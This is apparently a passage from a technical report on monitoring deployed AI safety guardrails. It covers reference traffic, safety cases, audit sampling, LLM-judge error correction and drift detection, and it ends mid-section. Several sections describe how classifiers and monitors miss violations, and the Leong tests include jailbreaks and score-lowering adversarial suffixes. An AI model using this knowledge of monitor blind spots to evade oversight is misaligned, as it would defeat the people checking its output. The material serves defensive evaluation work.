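Zhang and Ren's study shows what can happen when an approval relies on figures from outside the deployment. They trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, with positive examples from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and negative ones from a forum for teenagers. They then tested it on Reddit posts not used in training and on 20,000 items from a company's chatbot logs, which included users' prompts and the model's replies.

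| | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs | Chatbot logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% | 99.88% |
| Recall | 96.03% | 35.96% | 93.26% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision (share of flagged items that are violations) | 98.13% | 30.19% | 82.18% |

These rates imply that the logs contained 89 violations. The detector caught 32, missed 57 and wrongly flagged 74 acceptable items. Accuracy, which here equals adherence, still went up.

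In Zhang and Ren's figures, the real deterioration between the Reddit test and the logs was in recall. An operator who relied on the Reddit test would have expected to miss 4% of violations and would have missed 64%. Zhang and Ren instead blame a high level of false refusal for making such detectors "almost unusable" in deployment. Precision did fall, but the rarity of violations alone explains that. Violations made up about half of the Reddit data but only 0.4% of the logs, so a detector with exactly the Reddit error rates would have caught about 85 violations in the logs and wrongly flagged about 352 acceptable items. Its precision would have been roughly 20%, lower than the 30% observed.

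This may be partly because models write differently from people. When Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, recall fell to 69.85%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. They report that more than 98% of the paraphrases stayed close to the originals by a standard measure of similarity. But one of the paraphrases they print leaves out the writer's statement that they feel alone, so recall may have fallen partly because some paraphrases dropped content.

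The retrained detector learned from items in the company's logs that the first version had wrongly flagged. It caught 83 of the 89 violations and wrongly flagged 18 items. Zhang and Ren do not state whether they kept the test logs separate from the training logs, so the improvement may be smaller on new traffic. The first version performed poorly from the start of deployment rather than getting worse over time. Monitoring against a baseline taken from Reddit would have had the same problem, because ordinary chatbot traffic would have looked abnormal on the first day.

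The reference period should therefore come from the operator's own traffic. Four weeks would give the running example 2.8 million conversations, about 2,800 of them violations, and would cover the weekly cycle four times. The operator should avoid weeks with launches or known incidents and label a sample to confirm that the guardrail met its limits. Without that check, a fault that existed from the beginning would be treated as normal, which could easily have happened with the Copilot email filter. A new product has no past traffic, so its operator can use a limited launch as a provisional reference and replace it later.

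### The assumptions behind approval

An approval also rests on assumptions about who will use the system and how. The operator should write each one down with an observable sign that it has failed and a date for review. If the operator in the running example approved its guardrail on 1 December 2026, its list might look like this:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Next review |
|---|---|---|
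| At least 95% of conversations are in English | Other languages exceed 5% of a week's traffic | 1 March 2027 |
| The chatbot can only answer questions | Its configuration lists a new tool, such as payments | Every release |
| The underlying model is the tested version | The version number changes, or scores on a fixed test set move | Every release, and monthly for rented models |
| Users are adults with general questions | A school or a hospital becomes a customer | 1 March 2027 |
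| Attackers are novices who reuse published jailbreaks | Someone finds a method that works on most forbidden requests | Monthly |

The hospital is on the list because, according to *ExpGuard*, most guardrail models deal mainly with general conversation and leave gaps in specialised medical, legal and financial content. Somebody has to look outside the company to check the last row. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions newly discovered ways to circumvent safeguards as one external development, and these don't show up in an operator's own configuration. Review dates prompt a check even if none of the expected signs appear.

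### Safety cases

A safety case shows which assumptions an approval depends on. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", in the words of a UK defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If the application or environment changes, the argument no longer supports the approval.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise risk above a set level. Supporting claims include that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

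To supply evidence, a red team (people whom the developer pays to attack its safeguards) records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer feeds the results into an estimate of yearly harm:

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards work by delaying attackers. If evading them takes four extra weeks, an attacker needs fourteen weeks to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after ten, and some attackers give up before then. When a new jailbreak shortens the delay, *p*(*t*) rises at every *t*, which raises the estimated harm.

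The red team keeps working after launch, and the developer commits to correcting the deployment within a month if the forecast risk approaches the limit. In the example simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push risk over the limit, so a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow for harms that unfold in days. They also describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

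The evidence that safeguards will stay in place is weak. It consists of the developer's own commitments and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out an internal mistake like the setting that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filter.

Most operators could keep the structure without the risk model. Each row of the assumption table serves as a claim, and if the sign listed in that row appears, the approval lapses until someone retests the guardrail.

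### When the intent itself changes

Traffic statistics can't show that a policy's owners have changed their minds, because the same conversations arrive and the guardrail gives them the same scores. An LLM judge will also keep applying the old interpretation until someone edits the written policy. To detect such a change, the owners have to regularly re-label stored examples without seeing the earlier labels, perhaps every quarter and after any new law or product launch.

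Suppose a clause forbids encouraging self-harm, and the operator has 200 borderline examples. When the owners approved the clause, they took self-harm to mean suicide and cutting. After advice from clinicians, they decide that extreme fasting also counts, and that survivors should be allowed to describe past attempts. Relabelling the examples changes 12 of the 200 labels. Nine conversations about fasting become violations, and three survivors' accounts become acceptable.

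| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the set | 100 | 106 |
| Violations the guardrail misses | 10 | 17 |
| Acceptable examples in the set | 100 | 94 |
| Acceptable examples it blocks | 6 | 7 |
| Decisions that match the labels | 184 (92%) | 176 (88%) |

The guardrail's 200 decisions are the same in both columns. It let through eight of the nine fasting conversations and blocked two of the three survivors' accounts, so it matches ten of the twelve old labels but only two of the new ones. If the operator requires 90% agreement on this set, the guardrail used to pass and now fails, even though neither the traffic nor the software has changed.

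Because the set consists of hard cases, the share of live decisions that are now wrong may differ from the 6% of labels that flipped. To find the effect on live traffic, the operator needs a fresh audit sample labelled under the new reading.

Some flips may also come from inconsistent labelling. To estimate how many, the owners can re-label examples from a clause whose meaning has not changed. If 4 in 200 flip there, about 4 of the 12 could be noise. The labellers' reasons also help distinguish noise from a real change, since random errors would be unlikely to be concentrated in fasting and survivors' accounts. The operator should then update the written policy and keep both sets of labels with their dates. Otherwise, an engineer who later sees agreement drop from 92% to 88% may look for a fault in the classifier.

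### What official texts ask of operators

US guidance does not yet require any of this. The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues catalogues problems drawn from three workshops and 87 papers, but imposes no requirements. It describes best practices for monitoring as "nascent" and finds a lack of trusted standards. Workshop participants worried about keeping up with changing policy, and one asked how to keep documentation up to date as it changes.

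The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a high-risk system's technical file to include a plan for *post-market monitoring* (Article 72; text as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act defines this monitoring as providers' work to collect and review experience from a system's use, so that they can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The duty falls on the provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name. A company that only uses somebody else's system is a "deployer". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, so the list covers a chatbot that screens job applicants but not a general chatbot.

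The dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. Obligations on the listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

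However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties for those products as applicable since 2 August 2026. Both accounts could be right. According to Digital Policy Alert, the original proposal delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which cover how high-risk systems are classified and the obligations that follow, while Article 72 is in Chapter IX. A maker of medical devices that contain high-risk AI should not assume it has until 2028 to start monitoring them.

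## Measuring errors with labelled samples

To check whether a guardrail is within the limits set on misses and over-blocking, its operator has to find out which of its live decisions were wrong. This requires an audit sample, a set of live conversations that the operator picks by a known random rule and has people label against the current policy. The labellers should not see the guardrail's decision, because it may sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports as a limitation that its labelling form showed an automated verdict, which biased the human labels towards that verdict.

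### What blocked conversations can show

Over-blocking is the easier error to measure. The guardrail in the running example blocks 1,089 conversations a day. If people label a random 200 of them and find 92% acceptable, the operator can estimate about 1,000 wrongful blocks a day, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 40. Almost all traffic is acceptable, so dividing by the total of 100,000 daily conversations gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

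The other 8% of the blocks are violations that the guardrail caught, about 90 a day. Reviewing blocked conversations can't show how many violations it missed, because every miss is among the 98,911 conversations that passed. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, reviewers of blocked conversations would find about 60 violations a day instead of 90. They would see the same drop if recall stayed at 90% and users attempted 67 violations a day instead of 100. The guardrail would miss 40 violations a day in the first case and 7 in the second, and only labels on passed conversations can tell the two apart.

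### Why random labels find so few misses

Ten misses among 98,911 passed conversations is about 1 in 10,000. An operator that labels 1,000 random passed conversations a day will find an average of 0.1 misses a day, so it finds none on nine days out of ten. After recall falls to 60%, the average rises to 0.4, and the operator still finds none on two days out of three.

A random sample with no misses still puts an upper bound on the share of passed conversations that are misses. If that share is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* random labels is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An operator that finds no misses in *n* labels can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies the rule to an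 automated judge of factual errors. People reviewed 25 of the judge's apparent false alarms and found that none were genuine, which bounds the share of apparent false alarms that are genuine at about 12%.

To establish an upper limit of 1 miss per 10,000 passed conversations, the operator needs to label 30,000 of them without finding a single miss. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of work. The guardrail in the example would probably fail this test even when working normally, since 30,000 of its passed conversations contain three misses on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none. Large platforms have the same problem. Meta's *prevalence metric* page explains that for violations people rarely view, the company can estimate only an upper limit.

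### Sampling where misses are likely

Misses are often conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold. Suppose all 10 daily misses are among the 500 highest-scoring passed conversations. Then 2% of that band are misses, and labelling 100 conversations from it each day should find 2 on average. After recall falls to 60%, if all 40 daily misses are still in the band, labelling 100 should find 8. If the average were still 2, finding 8 or more would happen by chance on about one day in 900.

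Dividing traffic into groups and sampling each at its own rate is called stratified sampling. To get back to a figure for all traffic, the operator weights each group by its size:

estimated misses = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *N*<sub>*h*</sub> · *m*<sub>*h*</sub> / *n*<sub>*h*</sub>

*N*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of passed conversations in group *h*, *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number that people labelled, and *m*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of misses they found. Two misses in the band give an estimate of 500 × 2/100, or 10 misses a day. With 90 caught violations from the sample of blocked conversations, the estimated miss rate is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

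One day's figure is very noisy, so the operator should pool a week of labels. It would then find about 14 misses in 700 labels. Even if it knew the number of caught violations exactly, the 95% range for the miss rate would still run from roughly 5% to 14.5%. The top of that range is just below the 15% limit from the previous section.

The band has a blind spot. A new kind of harm may look harmless to the classifier, score low and never enter the band, so the operator has to keep labelling some random conversations elsewhere. A daily plan might look like this:

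| Group | Conversations | Labels | Conversations each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,089 | 200 | 5 |
| Passed, 500 highest scores | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Passed, all others | 98,411 | 100 | 984 |

The sample in the last row is a weak check. If 30 new misses a day all scored low, labellers would find one about every 33 days, and that one miss would add 984 to the day's estimate. A month with none found would give 3,000 clean labels, which, by the rule of three, would still be consistent with 98 misses a day outside the band. The operator should report this group separately, over several months, and investigate if even one miss turns up in it.

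Pinterest uses a smoother version of the same idea, without a sharp cutoff. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the company estimates the daily share of views that went to violating posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance. Each selected post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

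An audit that uses the guardrail's own scores to choose which posts to label can still give accurate estimates after those scores have gone stale. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the scores worse at separating violations from acceptable posts. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but their confidence intervals widened by 27% under moderate damage and 63% under severe damage. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduces precision. When the simulation raised them to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few posts that were unlikely to be selected carried very large weights.

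### How reliable LLM judges are

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, far more than people could read, so a language model does most of the labelling. Recent studies often find that such LLM judges agree with people around 90% of the time. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety labels on 269 of 300 conversations. Sandoval and Topcu used the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and measured 91.9% and 93.0% agreement on two large datasets, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.77. Finer distinctions are harder to label. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used automated labels to identify which of several policies a response had followed, and these matched one human rater on only 72 of 105 responses.

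A judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still make far more errors of one kind than the other. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 90.8% agreement on 500 responses between its judge and labellers who could not see the judge's verdict. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but called 43 of 314 safe ones unsafe, often because the topic sounded dangerous. This errs on the side of caution when a developer is testing a model, but an operator looking for rare misses would get mostly false flags. At the same 13.7% false-positive rate, the running example's passed traffic would produce about 13,500 false flags a day, alongside 10 real misses. Ordinary small talk should trigger fewer false flags than test responses to harmful requests, but the rate would have to fall more than a thousandfold before real misses outnumbered false flags.

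High agreement can also mean that the judge gives almost every response the same verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses in six languages. On advice about regulated matters such as finance, the model Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.09 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Most judges were more consistent on violence. The study measured whether judges agreed with themselves and each other, not whether they were right.

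*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four specialised automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts and found that their accuracy was close to chance. On some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so an operator cannot fix the problem just by combining several judges' votes. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that any judge gets right. The judges were also older than today's models. The result is therefore a warning about hard cases under attack, not an estimate of the typical error rate.

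A judge can also record a problem that never reaches the operator. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering assistant at the researchers' own company. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Its instructions let it grade only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about mishandled orders under brand voice, and the gate did not use those grades. An operator can avoid misfiled notes by giving the judge a separate category for every clause of the policy, and can catch a gate that ignores the judge's grades by feeding in a few known violations and checking whether they appear in the final count.

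Ordinary code can check some clauses without a judge. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated flight-booking assistant against 20 policies and could check 16 of them with code, such as whether the assistant quoted prices only in dollars.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real misses and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations. Applied to all passed traffic in the running example, it flags 9 real misses and 989 acceptable conversations a day. After the policy's recall falls to 60%, the judge flags 36 real misses and the same 989 acceptable conversations. Its total rises by less than 3%, even though real misses have quadrupled.

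If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can subtract their effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*θ* is the true share of violations, *p* is the share the judge flags, *r* is the judge's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. To measure *r* and *f*, people have to label some of the items the judge checked.

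Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, skips the error rates. It takes the judge's average over many items and adds the mean difference between the human and judge labels on a small sample:

*θ* = (share the judge flags) + (mean of human label − judge label)

As an example, one week of the 500-conversation band contains 3,500 conversations. People label a random 700 and find 17 misses, slightly more than the expected 14. The judge flags 50 of the same 700, including 15 of the 17 misses. It also flags 188 of the other 2,800 (6.71%). Its recall is 15/17, or 88.2%. Its false-positive rate is 35/683, or 5.12%, which is higher than on ordinary traffic because conversations near the threshold are harder to judge. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is (6.71 − 5.12) / (88.2 − 5.12), or 1.91%. The prediction-powered estimate is 6.71% + (17 − 50)/700, or 2.00%.

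Both corrections land near the true 2%, but the example flatters them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for how far each estimate typically strays from the truth (its standard error), and these favour the people:

| Method | Estimated share | Misses a day | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.43% | 12.1 | 0.58 |
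| Rogan–Gladen | 1.91% | 9.6 | 1.16 |
| Prediction-powered | 2.00% | 10.0 | 0.97 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.32% | 11.6 | 0.52 |

Adding the judge made the first two corrected estimates less precise than the 700 human labels alone. The plain prediction-powered estimate helps only if the judge's rate of disagreement with people is lower than the violation rate. Here the judge disagrees on 37 of 700 items (5.3%), and only about 2% are violations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the tuned version, which starts from the violation rate in the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the gap between the judge's flag rates on the unlabelled and labelled items. The best *λ* here is about 0.25, which cuts the standard error by about a tenth.

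*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen correction. By its formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both violations and acceptable items beats human labels alone only when violations make up between about 6% and 94% of the items. Few guardrails have a violation rate anywhere near 6% among the items they let through.

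The Rogan–Gladen correction can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens when the judge flags a smaller share of items than its estimated false-positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got negative values in three of four cases on one dataset, where the false-positive rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which adds no information. Dobi and colleagues start correcting once the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the share it measures. For all passed traffic in the running example, that threshold would be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's false-positive rate is that low would take 300,000 conversations that people had labelled acceptable, with none flagged by the judge.

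The two corrections also differ in which old human labels they can reuse. Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate is wrong if violations are more or less common in the human-labelled set than in live traffic. If the operator reused a stored set that was half violations, the judge in the example would flag 46.7% of it. The correction would then add 3.3 points instead of subtracting 4.7, giving an estimate of 10%, or 50 misses a day instead of 10. Rogan–Gladen would still work if the judge's error rates were the same on the stored set and live traffic, but they often differ because stored sets tend to contain borderline cases. The safest approach is to measure the judge on a fresh part of the audit sample, as Pinterest does.

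### Letting the judge choose what people read

Even if a judge raises too many false flags to count misses accurately, it can help people find them. Suppose again that 30 misses a day of a new kind score too low to enter the band. The judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate reads all 98,411 conversations outside the band and flags 27 of these misses, along with 984 acceptable conversations. If people label 100 of the flagged conversations each day, they find almost three misses, instead of one every 33 days. The flagged conversations become another group in the weighted estimate.

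This is affordable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge on short items, or about $150 a day here, though long conversations would cost more. The judge applies only the written policy, so people still need to read some conversations that neither the guardrail nor the judge has flagged.

Labellers make mistakes too, and at these rates their mistakes matter. A labeller who wrongly marks 1% of acceptable conversations in the band as violations adds one false miss a day to the two real ones. Having a second person check every apparent miss removes most of these errors and takes little extra work, because there are so few to check.

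### Rechecking the judge

The judge may also change, since it is usually a model that another company hosts and updates. A jump in measured misses could then come from the guardrail or from the judge. To tell which, Li has the current judge rescore an *anchor set*, a fixed set of human-labelled items, at regular intervals. If the scores on these items change, the judge must have changed. In an experiment that silently replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

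An anchor set cannot detect errors that arise when the traffic changes but the judge does not. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose agreement with people just because new kinds of cases arrive. Detecting this requires people to label recent conversations as well. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people label about 300 items every week, spread across the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards newer material. The judge's scores stayed within the range of human disagreement throughout a large trial, but the reviewers repeatedly found patterns of failure that the agreement figures did not show. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest combines both checks, sending a random part of each day's sample to people and retesting the judge on a "golden set"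 labelled by experts.

In the running example, the 700 weekly human labels in the band already cover the second check. Deciding whether a week's change in any of these figures is more than noise is a separate problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prediction-powered estimate to that problem.

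### Appeals, user reports and moderator queues

Most operators already have some labels they did not pay for, from users who appeal blocks, users who report bad replies, and moderators who work through a queue. None of these sources provides a random sample, and each is biased differently.

Appeals come only from people the guardrail blocked, so they contain no information about misses. They are also a poor measure of over-blocking. Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal and no one else does. The operator would receive about 50 appeals a day and uphold all of them, and could conclude that every block is a mistake, although 8% are correct. Making the appeal button easier to find might then double the number of successful appeals without any change in the guardrail.

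User reports can reveal misses, but mainly those that upset somebody. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, do not report content they were looking for, and file too few reports in rare categories to track them. Across Pinterest's policies, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content. A rise in reports may also follow a news story or a new report button.

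Moderators' labels are usually more careful, but they cover only the items selected for the queue. If items are selected by the guardrail's score, the queue misses low-scoring violations, just as the high-scoring band does. The operator cannot correct the result by weighting because it does not know each item's chance of selection. Changing the threshold for entering the queue will also change the share of violations that moderators find there, even if the traffic and guardrail stay the same.

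All three kinds of label arrive late. A user may report a conversation days afterwards, and a moderator may take another week to review it, so a chart of confirmed misses by date will tend to show a misleading improvement in the most recent weeks. The operator can correct for this by comparing weekly counts taken after the same delay, for example 14 days after each week ended.

These labels are better for finding examples than for estimating rates. If a single credible report describes a harm that the guardrail has never caught, the operator can search its logs for similar conversations and make them a new group in the next audit sample.

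## Watching for change without labels

Labelling an audit sample takes days, but an operator can compute some signals from its logs immediately, without knowing which decisions were right. These include the block rate, the distributions of inputs and classifier scores, disagreement between two classifiers, and accuracy estimates based on the classifier's own confidence.

The block rate is mainly useful for detecting a broken filter. It falls to zero if the filter stops running, and it rises sharply if an update makes the filter block far more harmless traffic. A gradual loss of recall barely changes it, as the running example showed. The block rate alone also can't show why it changed. If blocks rise from 1,089 to 1,178 a day, violations may have doubled, or harmless users may have started writing about subjects that the classifier scores highly.

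### Comparing scores

Scores carry more information than blocks, because they can move without crossing the threshold. An operator can store the scores from the reference period and compare recent ones with them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max<sub>*s*</sub> |*F*<sub>now</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*s*)|

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of conversations that score *s* or less. *D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

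The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, sorts the scores into bands instead:

PSI = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub>) · ln(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> / *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of scores in band *i* during the reference period and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

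Suppose the scores in the running example fall into four bands, with the blocking threshold above 0.5. The table compares the decline in recall from 90% to 60% with a harmless change, in which 5,000 conversations move from the lowest band to the next because of a new group of students.

| Score | At approval | Recall falls to 60% | Students arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 85,000 |
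| 0.1 to 0.5 | 8,411 | 8,411 | 13,411 |
| 0.5 to the threshold | 500 | 530 | 500 |
| Blocked | 1,089 | 1,059 | 1,089 |
| *D* | | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| PSI | | 0.00003 | 0.026 |

For the students, the lowest band contributes (0.85 − 0.90) × ln(0.85/0.90), or 0.003, to the PSI. The next band contributes (0.134 − 0.084) × ln(0.134/0.084), or 0.023. The harmless change therefore has a PSI about a thousand times that of the harmful one, though neither reaches 0.1.

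The KS statistic has the same problem. With *n* conversations on each side, *D* has to exceed about 1.36 · √(2/*n*) to be significant at the 5% level. For one day's traffic that threshold is 0.006, so the students would set off an alarm at once. Detecting the loss of recall would take about 41 million conversations on each side, more than a year of traffic.

The operator can do better by comparing only the conversations that score at least 0.5. The guardrail used to block 68.5% of these and now blocks 66.6%. A gap of that size becomes statistically significant with about 10,400 high-scoring conversations from each period, or roughly a week's worth. This works only if the new misses still score at least 0.5.

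### Comparing inputs and classifiers

Very different conversations can get the same score, so some monitors compare embeddings instead. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity function *k*, which is close to 1 for two nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 · average *k*(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old and new conversations are as similar to each other as conversations within each group are, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero. If users take up a new topic, the new conversations are more similar to each other than to the old ones, and MMD rises. When Leong tested this on 120 artificial shifts in traffic to safety classifiers, it raised an alarm in the first full window of 100 prompts every time. The alarm came equally fast for every shift, so its speed didn't indicate how serious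 a shift was.

A test this sensitive also reacts to changes that do no damage. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on images. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed objects from half of the possible angles and the new photographs showed them from the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests also found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set lean slightly more to the right. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "harmful shift" for changes that make a model perform excessively worse than it did under normal conditions, and neither of these differences would count.

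Of the representations that Rabanser and colleagues tried, the classifier's own output probabilities were the best overall for detecting shifts. But when a shift affected only 10% of the images, the test detected it 66% of the time with 10,000 images. In the running example, violations make up 0.1% of traffic, a much smaller share than that 10%.

Disagreement between classifiers is closer to what the operator cares about because it concerns decisions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of itself. On familiar inputs, the versions mostly agree with the original. The system raises an alarm if they disagree more than they did on held-out familiar data. It gave few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the accuracy of a model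 trained on earlier records had hardly changed. On tissue images from other hospitals, where accuracy had dropped, it detected the problem 99% of the time from 50 images. Its results were much less stable on a small heart-disease dataset, where the detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

In a simpler version, an operator can run a second classifier on the same traffic. But both classifiers may have learned from similar data, in which case they share blind spots. Raw counts of their disagreements have the same problem as the LLM judge's flags, because most disagreements concern harmless conversations.

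### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong tested a KS monitor on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five new kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, real jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with a computer-generated suffix that lowers DeBERTa's score. Repeating each test with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs, or "cells".

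The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the run. Leong counted an alarm as a success, or "control-validated detection", only if it came after the change and a paired run without any change raised no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 cells (86.8%). In the other 106, it also raised an alarm, but either before the change or on the unchanged run as well. The alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change with a window of 100, and 45.6 with a window of 200.

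| Average delay, in prompts | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Real jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The two larger classifiers were slowest on paraphrases and Singlish, while DeBERTa was slowest on suffixes. An operator that replaces its classifier therefore can't assume the old monitor settings will work as well.

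The delays are short partly because all the prompts were harmless before the change and most were harmful after it, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have moved. Leong cautions that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. With the long texts, for example, the test software cut every prompt after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of them, but the monitor still succeeded in 143 of the 160 cells.

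Real changes usually affect a small part of the traffic. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the KS monitor caught 80% of changes only when the new kind of prompt made up at least 20% of traffic. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time lowered that threshold to 4%, but took more than 900 prompts. If violations doubled in the running example, they would rise from 0.1% of traffic to 0.2%, which is still below both thresholds.

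The monitor also raised false alarms, in between 2.0% (Text-Moderation) and 9.5% (DeBERTa) of runs of 500 harmless prompts. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would go through 200 such runs and get roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also raises the false-alarm rate, which rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong gave DeBERTa a mixture that included chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%, which is another reason to take the reference period from the operator's own logs. Creative writing caused most of the increase, even though Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe before the test. Some of those may have been harmless stories, in which case the filtering also removed examples of over-blocking.

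### An automatic correction that failed silently

Leong also tested whether a system could protect itself after an alarm, before any labels arrived. The method, conformal prediction, gives each item a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. It uses labelled examples to calibrate the sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. If a set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains.

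The 90% rate holds only if new traffic resembles the labelled examples. After an alarm, the system therefore tried to give more weight to the old examples that looked most like the new traffic:

*w*(*x*) = P<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / P<sub>old</sub>(*x*)

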